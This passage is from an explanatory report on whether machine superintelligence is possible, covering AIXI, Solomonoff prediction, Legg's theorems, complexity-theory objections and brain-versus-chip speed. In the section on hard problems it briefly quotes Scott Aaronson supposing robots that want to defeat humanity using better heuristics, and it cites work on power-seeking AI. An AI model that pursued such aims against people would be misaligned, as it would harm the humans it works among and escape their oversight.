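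The same reasoning works for random processes. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that a weighted mixture of predictors loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than any predictor in it with weight w. For a random process with Kolmogorov complexity K, Solomonoff's predictor therefore loses at most about K bits more than a predictor that knew the process from the start. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the average extra loss per symbol tends to zero. The bound on total extra loss holds for every computable process and requires no prior knowledge of any of them, but it is weaker when K is large. If the shortest description of some part of the world takes a billion bits, the bound permits a billion bits of extra loss.

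### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is anything that turns actions into percepts, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a simulated economy, and it includes the rule for handing out rewards. A policy fixes what the agent does after every possible history. The Legg-Hutter measure gives each policy a score:

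Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν) over all computable environments ν

The terms are as follows:

- π is the policy whose intelligence is in question.
- ν is one environment, and K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The factor 2^(−K(ν)) therefore gives simple environments more weight.
- V(π, ν) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment. Later rewards usually count for less, and the total always lies between 0 and 1.
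- Υ(π) is the policy's intelligence, which also lies between 0 and 1.

AIXI is the policy with the highest score. For an agent that lives for m steps and counts all rewards equally, Hutter's formula for the action at step t is

aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−|p|)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given series of percepts, past and future, in response to the agent's actions. The bracket is the total reward in that future. Each remaining Σ runs over the percepts that might arrive at one step, and each "max" assumes the agent will take the best action available at that step. "Arg max" picks the first action of the best plan. After the next percept arrives, the agent discards the programs that predicted a different one and repeats the calculation.

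For example, suppose that a gambling machine has two levers and that the 10-bit and 15-bit programs are again the only two that fit. Under both programs, lever A always pays 0.6. Lever B always pays nothing under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one. With one round left, A has an expected reward of 0.6 and B of only 1/33, so AIXI pulls A. With many rounds left, one pull of B might be worthwhile because it reveals which program is right. The pull loses 0.6 with probability 32/33, and it gains 0.4 a round for the rest of the game with probability 1/33. The expected loss and gain are equal when 48 rounds are left. With more than 48 left, AIXI tries B once, even though its formula has no separate term for curiosity, and goes back to A if B pays nothing.

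According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. It doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. For example, a program that already knows chess would beat it in AIXI's first game. AIXI is a method of learning, so it is fair to compare it with a neural network's design and training procedure, given the same data, but not with a trained network.

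Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy, because every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two policies that differ somewhere, there is an environment that, from the point where they differ, always rewards the first and never the second. AIXI is still optimal in the sense that it has the highest average reward across environments, but this is true by definition.

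### Incomputability and the cost of approximation

No computer can run AIXI. Finding all the programs that fit the data would require deciding whether a program that has printed nothing yet will ever print anything, which is the halting problem again. A computer can approximate the weights from below by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine how close the approximation is.

Hutter described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of length at most *l* that take at most time *t* per step. Each action takes on the order of t × 2^*l* work, so raising *l* by one bit doubles the work. Genewein and colleagues accept that brute-force versions need very rapid growth in computing power to make steady gains in intelligence. They mention a more sophisticated approximation that Joel Veness and others published in 2011, but say that practical algorithms that scale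 remain elusive.

Learning can greatly reduce the computation this takes. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* analyses a universal search that guesses solutions in order of probability. If the shortest description of a solution takes ℓ bits and checking it takes a time T, the search takes about 2^ℓ × T. A solution of 60 bits needs around 10¹⁸ guesses. But a searcher that has solved similar problems can give short names to recurring pieces of code. If this shortens the description to 30 bits, the search needs about a billion guesses and runs a billion times faster. Experience therefore helps much more than raw computing power, at least for problems that resemble earlier ones.

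### Scores that depend on the universal machine

Changing the universal Turing machine changes the results for Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictor by no more than a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor recovers from bad starting assumptions because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so bad assumptions can stop it from ever taking the action that would correct them.

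The main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can design a universal machine that gives a lot of weight to a world exactly like the ordinary one, except that any departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy. While it does so, the two worlds look identical, so it never gets evidence against the one that punishes departures. It departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from following it. In a task that rewards correct predictions of a random-looking string of bits, the policy might get only every third bit right, and AIXI would then do worse than tossing a coin.

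An agent's Legg-Hutter score depends heavily on which machine sets the weights. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine sets them. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum under some choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another bad choice of machine, which stops AIXItl from taking any action.

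Leike and Hutter concede that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine doesn't help much, because someone has to choose the standard and some bad machines would still qualify. For example, a dogmatic machine that holds AIXI to a given policy until the expected reward falls to 0.001 needs only 10 extra bits to run a standard machine's programs.

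More exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. But an agent that tries everything will eventually try something fatal, and Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

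AIXI also can't model a world that contains itself, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable. It can't represent that its thinking happens in a physical machine that its own actions might damage, and it can't correctly model a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses both problems with a theory in which agents reason about environments that contain other agents like themselves. A real superintelligence would be part of the world, so AIXI is a poor guide to how one would behave, even if it is useful as an upper limit.

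### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's predictor fits on one line, but no computer can run it. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), asked whether some equally simple program could do nearly as well. He counted a program as able to learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, and he allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. The answer is still no:

1. Take any predictor program P.
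2. Write a second program that runs P and always prints the opposite of what P predicts. P gets every symbol of this sequence wrong.
3. The second program is only a few lines longer than P, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than P.
4. If P can learn every sequence with a complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. P must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

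The theorem fits premise 2 rather well, because Legg also showed how to construct, for every n, a predictor of only slightly more than n bits that learns all sequences of complexity up to n. There is therefore no best computable predictor, since a larger one can always learn everything a given predictor is guaranteed to learn, and more. The theorem does rule out writing a predictor of very great generality in only a few lines of code.

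Even that needs qualification, because the sequences that defeat simple predictors take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg proved that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, which includes any sequence that anyone is likely to meet, but the program needs an impossible amount of computing time. For practical purposes, then, a predictor needs built-in complexity mainly to save time. For example, the rules of Go are short, so a short program could in principle find perfect play by trying every possible game, but DeepMind's AlphaZero had to learn a great deal to play well in a reasonable time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also uses AlphaZero as an example to study what a learner with limited computing power can get from data.

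A neural network with a hundred billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 1.6 trillion bits, so a predictor can be very complex. Legg's second theorem is more of a problem. It shows that any consistent system of axioms has a threshold of complexity. For levels above it, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns everything up to that level, even when it does. Legg estimated the threshold at around 1,000 bits and concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, as it has in modern machine learning.

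### Where humans are on the scale

AIXI's score is an upper limit, but that doesn't show that people score far below it. If a person's behaviour is computable, though, some program scores higher than that person. This is because no computable policy reaches AIXI's score, but Leike and Hutter showed that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to it. For example, a table listing AIXI's action for every possible history of the first million steps would do almost as well as AIXI if later rewards counted for very little. Nobody could work out the table, but it is finite, so a program containing it exists.

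This establishes premise 2 only in its weakest form, because the gap between the person and the maximum score could be 0.3 or 0.0000003. The theory alone cannot show where humans fall on the scale. Nobody can calculate a human's score, and that score also depends on the choice of universal machine. If every computable policy scores close to the maximum on some machine, so does the policy of any particular person.

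Separate evidence comes from the human brain. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because the brain works under tight constraints that other possible systems do not share. The table compares some of these constraints.

| Constraint | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 10¹¹ neurons, which have to fit inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
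| Energy | About 20 watts | Megawatts for a large machine |
| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second over optical links |
| Working memory | Only a handful of unrelated items at once | Can hold the text of several books |

Such a list shows that engineers could relax the constraints, but not that doing so would make a mind more intelligent. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, yet elephants are less intelligent than humans. More neurons also need more wiring, and a bigger brain has to send signals further. How the parts are organised must matter a great deal, and we can't tell from the constraints whether a better organisation is possible.

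Working memory is the most persuasive item, because its limit visibly gets in the way of thinking. People lose track of an argument with too many parts, and they do long multiplication on paper because they can't remember the intermediate results. Paper partly frees them from the limit, but they still have to bring the pieces back into mind a few at a time, and might never notice a connection between two facts on different pages. A system that could attend to all the pieces together would have a real advantage. Today's language models have this advantage only in part. They can take in several books, but Genewein and colleagues list very long tasks among the models' clear weaknesses.

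Evolution gives a different kind of reason to think that intelligence could exceed the human level. Natural selection favours greater intelligence only when it leads to more descendants. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A gene that made people slightly cleverer but required them to eat much more could easily have died out. Human brains are therefore probably a compromise between intelligence and constraints like these. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that humans developed a technological civilisation very soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to, so they are more likely to be near the minimum intelligence needed for it than near the maximum that biology permits.

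Bostrom's argument gives strong grounds to doubt that humans are at a limit of intelligence, since nothing in their history would have put them there. It is weaker evidence about how much more intelligent a mind could be, because returns to further intelligence might diminish quickly for reasons unrelated to food or childbirth.

Carlsmith also points to variation in cognitive ability among people and between species, and to machines that already match or beat humans at particular tasks. The differences among people are especially informative because they arise under the same basic constraints. An outstanding mathematician has roughly the same number of neurons as anyone else and runs on the same 20 watts, so most people must be some way below what even a human brain can do. Outstanding mathematicians might still be close to the limit, but games are evidence against this, at least for narrow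 skills. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years before AlphaGo, and even the best players turned out to have a lot of room to improve. This evidence doesn't show how far intelligence could exceed the human level, but together with the brain's constraints it makes a ceiling at that level very hard to believe.

### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

The theory would matter more in practice if existing methods already moved systems up the scale of intelligence. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, trains the model to approximate Solomonoff's kind of prediction.

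Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses, with a new coin for each sequence and every degree of bias equally likely. The network is not given the coin's bias, so it can at best estimate it from the tosses so far. The rules of probability give the ideal answer. After eight heads in ten tosses, the chance of another head is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 75 per cent. Training that reduces log loss pushes the network towards that answer. The trained network can then learn about each new coin from its tosses while its weights stay fixed.

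If the training sequences come from many kinds of process instead, the ideal predictor is a mixture of all those processes, weighted by how common they were in training and how well they fit the sequence so far. Solomonoff's predictor is the extreme case, in which the mixture contains every computable process and simpler ones have more weight. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to approximate it directly by training networks on the output of universal Turing machines running many different programs. The 2026 paper extends the idea to ordinary pretraining, on the grounds that the internet also contains a huge variety of processes. *From AGI to ASI* argues that since AIXI is a universal predictor with planning on top, a large pretrained model with a good planner might become a very general agent.

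*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good prediction doesn't show that a model weights programs by their length, since the model might only have picked up statistical regularities. The digits of π, for example, have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program prints them, but ordinary compression software finds no statistical pattern in them. The objection is correct that low log loss doesn't prove that a model weights programs by length. But it doesn't show that language models fail to find short programs, and the paper allows that a neural model may carry out algorithmic procedures.

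The effect of a small error in the approximation also depends on the environment. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose log loss in training is within η bits of the ideal. Averaged over environments in the same proportions as in training, the extra error is at most proportional to η. For a particular environment of complexity K, it can grow to the order of η × 2^K. If η is a thousandth of a bit, that is about 1 when K is 10 and about a million when K is 30. The error can grow this much because a predictor can predict very badly after an opening that almost never occurs in training, with almost no effect on its training score. In an environment that always begins with that opening, it fails repeatedly.

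So a model could do extremely well on average and still be unreliable on rare problems, including the kind of original research that a superintelligence would have to be good at. Li and Teng's results also suggest a partial remedy. If no task is more than C times as common in use as in training, the bound on the error grows roughly in proportion to C. Developers can therefore reduce the error on an important but rare family of tasks by adding training examples of it, but only if someone has thought of that family in advance.

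In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues call the whole argument "neither complete nor conclusive" and acknowledge that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. The argument assumes a network large enough to represent the ideal predictor and a training method good enough to find it. They leave open how far today's planning methods resemble AIXI's, and note that current models are still weak at continual learning and robust planning. They see no fundamental theoretical barrier between present methods and superintelligence, but don't rule out that one will turn up.

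## If humans can already compute anything, what is left for machines to exceed?

The theory of computation also supplies two objections to premise 2. The mathematics behind both is sound, but neither shows that machине intelligence is limited to the human level. The first objection is that humans are already universal. A person with enough time and paper can follow any program, so no machine could have thoughts that people could not have in principle. The second is that many problems are too hard for any computer, so a cleverer machine would soon get stuck where people do.

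### The universality objection

If a superintelligence is a program, Turing's clerk could run it by hand and produce the same output. A machine could then exceed a person only in speed or memory. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, says some experts think the human level is special because people are equivalent to universal machines in this way.

The equivalence can't make the human level of intelligence special, though, because so many things are equivalent in this way. With enough extra storage and time, a 1980s home computer could run any program that a modern data centre can, but nobody would call it as intelligent as a person. Turing universality puts the home computer, the person and the superintelligence in the same class without ranking their intelligence.

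David Deutsch has a better version, about understanding rather than following rules. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls people "universal explainers", who can create an explanation of anything that has one. If people lack the speed or memory to grasp something, he argues, computers can supply both. If another kind of mind could understand things that people never could, even with this help, he says part of the world would be inexplicable. He regards believing that as little different from believing in the supernatural.

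The success of science is good evidence that humans can explain a great deal. Deutsch's last step is weaker, because something people can't explain may still have an explanation. Chimpanzees will never understand the tides, for example, but the tides are not supernatural. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, but that is the claim in dispute.

John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, uses "universality" for something else, the ability of a learning system to improve itself without limit. Human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee it. People might build a machine as clever as themselves, which builds another just as clever, and so on for ever with no improvement. Hall considers three arguments that no system could have this ability:

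- Animals learn, but only up to a clear ceiling. Chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI, and humans may have a ceiling of their own.
- AI programs that were meant to keep learning have always run out of steam. The best-known examples are AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote to discover new concepts for themselves.
- A system that learns quickly has to favour some hypotheses over others, and this bias limits what it can learn.

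On the other side, Hall points out that Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than modern humans, yet their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He thinks only a general learning ability can explain why modern humans did so differently. He is most convinced by the argument from the scientific community. Individual scientists forget things, die, and get stuck in their ways, but the community can try many different biases until one fits. It has repeatedly given up innate intuitions, such as that the ground stays still. Hall concludes that machines may be faster and have more capacity than people, but will differ from them "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

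A few centuries of scientific progress can't show that such progress has no upper limit. Hall's conclusion also supports the universality objection less than it appears to, because he thinks the average individual mind may fall just short of universality. If only the community is universal, a single machine that could do what the community does would understand things that no individual could.

### Limited time and memory

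The obvious reply to the universality objection is that nobody has unlimited time and paper. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than 6,000 years per token.

Even an immortal clerk might not understand the results of his own computations. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to study human civilisation. Any resulting understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Searle was arguing for the much more controversial claim that computers don't understand anything, but his example does show that a person can carry out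 a program without having the thoughts that the program may produce.

Deutsch's version avoids this problem because he claims that people could understand the explanation, not just copy it out. This requires that every explanation can be broken into steps that fit in a human mind, and that a person can still understand how the steps fit together. Mathematics already has borderline cases. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. Mathematicians understand the proof's strategy but rely on machines to check the configurations. If the strategy itself were a million steps long and had no shorter summary, the proof might be impossible for anyone to understand.

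Minds are also easier to compare when time and questions are limited. Winchell (2025), in *Can machines think efficiently?*, observes that no general procedure can determine whether one Turing machine beats another on every question in an infinite set when both have unlimited time. With a finite list of questions and a fixed budget, anyone can run both machines and count the answers, and this is the kind of comparison that a claim of superintelligence makes.

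### Is quality more than speed and memory?

The universality objection raises a fair question about Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. If a person with enough time and memory could reproduce any program's output, quality superintelligence might be no more than greater speed and memory.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh has argued that speed alone doesn't make a mind more intelligent, using the example of a dog that thinks very fast but presumably still couldn't play chess. Yampolskiy isn't so sure, since nobody has spent thousands of years teaching a dog, and its brain is built much like a human's. He compares the dog to an Intel 286, a 1980s chip that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. However, the chip would also need a speech recognition program. Extra speed helps a mind that already has a suitable method or can find one, and it is unclear whether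 a dog could find one. Yampolskiy accepts that this is speculation until someone can test a simulated dog.

Looking up a name in an alphabetical list shows the difference between a better method and a faster machine. Suppose one person starts at the beginning and reads on, while another opens the list in the middle, sees which half the name must be in, and repeats this with that half. In a list of a million names, the first person may need a million looks and the second about 20, so the first must read 50,000 times faster to keep up. In a list of a billion names, the second person needs about 30 looks, and the first would have to read about 33 million times faster.

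A better method is therefore equivalent to a speed-up whose size depends on the problem and can grow without limit. If one method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n and another takes n², the better method is equivalent to a speed-up of about 300 trillion when n is 60. A fast enough machine could match it using the slower method, but nobody could build that machine. Quality superintelligence therefore differs in practice from greater speed and memory. Bostrom's definition also concerns practice, since he meant intellectual work that humans can't do *in practice*.

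People can also borrow methods. Anyone can learn to search a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, and then do it as well as the person who invented the method. A machine's method gives it a lasting advantage only if people can't adopt it, perhaps because it requires holding thousands of things in mind at once or is spread across billions of weights. Professional Go players have learned much from AlphaGo's games, but they can't run its network in their heads.

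### Hard problems and faster machines

The second objection is based on the number of steps needed to solve a problem. Computer scientists measure how this number grows with the size of the problem, n, which might be the number of names in a list or cities on a route. They usually consider the worst case, meaning the problem of each size that takes the most steps.

A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in at most a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the input. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. For example, a salesman may want to know whether he can visit 20 cities and return home within 5,000 kilometres. If someone shows him a route, he only has to add up the distances. Finding one himself is harder, because there are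 about 60,000 trillion possible routes. The best exact methods avoid trying them all, but in the worst case the time needed by every known exact method grows faster than any polynomial as the number of cities increases.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial algorithm for it would give polynomial algorithms for everything in NP. Finding the salesman's shortest route is NP-hard, as are many problems in scheduling, planning and design. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial algorithm that solves every case.

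The table shows why this matters when one machine is a million times faster than another. It gives the largest problem the faster machine can solve in a day if the slower one can solve a problem of 100 units in that time.

| How the cost grows | Slower machine | Machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 100 units | 100 million units |
| With the square of the size | 100 units | 100,000 units |
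| With the cube of the size | 100 units | 10,000 units |
| Doubles with each extra unit | 100 units | About 120 units |

In the second row, the faster machine can handle a problem 1,000 times larger, because 1,000 squared is a million. In the last row, each extra unit doubles the work, and 20 doublings multiply it by slightly more than a million, so the faster machine can handle only about 20 more units.

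Two considerations make this less bad for speed superintelligence than it looks. First, the faster machine still solves the original 100-unit problem in less than a tenth of a second, whichever row applies, so the growth in running time doesn't matter if the important problems are of a size that people can already handle. Second, algorithms can improve. Suppose someone finds a method whose running time rises by 10 per cent with each unit instead of doubling, with the same running time for the smallest problems. The slower machine could then solve a problem of about 727 units in a day. The running time is still exponential, so this improvement is possible even if P and NP are different, and it increases the size of problem that can be solved in a day by far more than the million-fold speed-up does.

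### Naam's argument and Branwen's reply

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, used computing demands like these to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion, in two posts that Branwen quotes at length. His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and least accurate methods need computing power that grows with the square of the molecule's size. If the difficulty of designing minds grows in the same way, he argues, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

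The 70 per cent seems to come from the square root of 2, which is about 1.4, or 70 per cent of 2. This result is strange because the AI could get a successor 100 per cent as intelligent by copying itself, as Branwen points out. Naam's second post has a more sensible model, from a reader called Paul Baumbart. A mind at level 1 can create a mind at level 2, and the difficulty of creating a mind rises with the square of its level. On the simplest reading, a mind at level 2 can do twice as much design work, so it can create a mind at level √8, or about 2.8. The next generations reach 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, approaching 4 but never passing it.

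This model has no runaway growth, but its final machine is still four times as good at AI research as the mind that started the process. Branwen replies that improvement can stop and still produce a superintelligence, as long as it stops somewhere above the human level. The model also holds computing power fixed, whereas a capable AI could acquire more. Yampolskiy points out that diminishing returns can still add up without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does even though each term is smaller than the last. But the first million terms of that sum add up to only about 14, so diminishing returns can also make progress extremely slow. The actual returns to AI research are an empirical question.

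Branwen reconstructs the broader argument from hard problems as a series of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve problems only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
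6. So any one AI makes little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so do all of them together.

Branwen answers the first premise by arguing that the proofs of hardness concern algorithms that are exactly right in every case, which hardly anyone needs. Delivery companies plan good routes every day. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. They have also found the exact optimum for a problem with 85,900 cities, which makes the second premise look doubtful too. Another approach is to change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can work well if someone puts barcodes on the floor. Naam mentioned protein folding as a hard problem, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins without simulating how they fold.

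Against the third premise, Branwen notes that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Two agents can face the same exponential curve while one of them has better code, specialised chips and a million times more hardware. The table shows that this advantage may add only 20 units to the problem size an agent can handle if each unit doubles the computation needed, so the reply also depends on approximations and better algorithms. The best version of the reply comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes. He argues that robots that wanted to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

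The fourth and fifth premises fail in competitions. A runner who is a fraction of a second faster wins the race, and small advantages add up. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If every game had a winner, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Branwen adds that brains have had diminishing returns too. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse without seeming 11 times as clever, but a human has about 113 times as many as a cat, and that difference has had enormous consequences.

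The sixth premise depends on the first five, and Branwen rejects the seventh because many copies could change the world even if each was no smarter than a person.

These replies refute the general argument, but a superintelligence would still be unable to solve some problems. Errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially, so each extra day of accurate forecasting requires measurements that are more precise by a constant factor. A small advantage over a competitor doesn't help here, and an approximate answer soon becomes useless. Encryption is similar, because a nearly correct key is no better than a wrong one. Branwen responds that spies rarely attack the mathematics. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency instead stole keys, tampered with hardware and exploited faulty software. This is a good answer about spying, but intelligence alone still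 might not break a well-designed code.

Recent experience mostly favours Branwen. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the complexity theorists' blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances in computing have already brought most of the benefits expected if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbroken. In any case, hardness results apply to human brains as well. If a problem is intractable for every computer, and the brain does nothing that a computer can't, then people can't solve it in general either. Such results limit superintelligence, but not to the human level.

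### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A more specific argument from complexity concerns how developers make AI, not what it can do afterwards. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that the mind may be a form of computation, but claim to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable. They conclude that AGI in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely and that today's systems are "decoys".

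Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The terms are as follows:

- s is a situation, written as a string of at most n bits and drawn at random.
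- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a human might show in situation s.
- |Bₛ| / |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat chance. It can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some polynomial such as 1/n².

This is a very weak requirement. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and ε(n) is 1/n², then A has to be right only 50.01 per cent of the time when n is 100. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink faster than a polynomial either.

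The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. A computer receives examples of inputs with a 0 or 1 attached, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The computer has to work out which. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method that always works.
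2. Give it the examples from Hirahara's problem in place of human behaviour, and run it several times.
3. Test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one clearly beats chance, a short program that predicts the labels must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no such program.
4. The method has now solved Hirahara's problem efficiently, which is impossible if NP-hard problems are intractable even for algorithms that use randomness.
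5. Therefore no such learning method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 2. The examples in Hirahara's problem can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas Dr. Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour. Her method could work well on people and still fail on Hirahara's examples. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn *everything* of this kind, which computer scientists already knew.

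Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. It doesn't depend on the data being about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and "prove" that no system can learn to classify them. Neural networks have been classifying them since 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

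Human behaviour is structured. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can have built-in biases that suit this structure, just as some neural networks have biases that suit photographs. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their ideal conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. But these conditions don't give a lower bound, because they make the task easier in some ways and harder in another, by requiring the method to work on any data. Guerzhoy claims only that the question of whether human behaviour is learnable is still open.

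One could try to repair the proof by bringing back the universality objection. If people can carry out any algorithm, some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as the output of a code designed to hide its workings. Guerzhoy replies that people can't do much of this in their heads, so they use pencil and paper. Learning becomes easier if the data includes what they write down. If the data leaves out these written steps, the task is no longer a natural one. Nobody would deny that a machine has human-level intelligence just because it can't guess the contents of a message encrypted with a secret key.

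Even a repaired theorem would be hard to apply to real systems. It would describe what happens as n grows without limit, and NP-hardness doesn't show at what size a problem becomes impractical to solve. It would also cover only systems that learn by imitating people. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games, and became much better than any human.

So far, mainly Guerzhoy has continued the dispute. He published his reply in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published van Rooij and colleagues' paper. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from the existence of people. Physical processes on Earth produced human-level minds. If producing them is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks anyone forced to choose should sooner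 doubt that P and NP are different.

We don't have to make that choice, because a problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the particular case that matters. Guerzhoy makes the same point about worst cases. Evolution also didn't work by sampling human behaviour, so its success doesn't contradict a theorem about learning from such samples.

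## How much faster can a digital mind think, and what does speed buy?

Premise 3, that better hardware can run the same program faster, is the least disputed of the five, since anyone who has replaced an old computer has seen it happen. People do disagree about how much faster than a brain a digital mind could run, and how useful the extra speed would be. The usual figure is ten million times faster. No existing system comes close to that, and for many kinds of work a speedup that large would make little difference.

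### Neurons and chips

The figure comes from the passage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reprints. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second. Signals travel along axons, the fibres that connect neurons, at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second.

Bostrom rightly concludes from these numbers that the brain has to do a great many things at once, because anything it does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. He is also right that slow signals limit its size. If a signal has to cross the brain and return within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be no more than about 60 centimetres across, while a machine that used light could be 1,500 kilometres across.

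But a neuron does much more work each time it fires than a circuit on a chip does in one clock tick. The neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and tens of billions of neurons do this in parallel. Each circuit completes only a small operation, such as part of a multiplication.

Counting only the steps that must happen in sequence gives a fairer comparison of speed. Each layer of a neural network works on the previous layer's output, and a language model normally has to finish one token before it starts the next. A network of 100 layers that produces 100 tokens a second therefore does 10,000 layer steps a second, about 50 times a neuron's maximum firing rate. The chip's clock ticks 200,000 times during each step. Nobody knows how many layer steps are equivalent to one round of firing in the brain, so even the ratio of 50 doesn't measure how much faster the network thinks.

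A digital mind could also think more slowly than a human. The highest estimate in Sotala's survey is that a faithful upload would need 10²⁵ FLOPS to run at human speed, and today's largest supercomputers reach roughly 10¹⁸. On that estimate, an upload would take about four months to experience one second, even though its transistors would switch ten million times faster than neurons fire.

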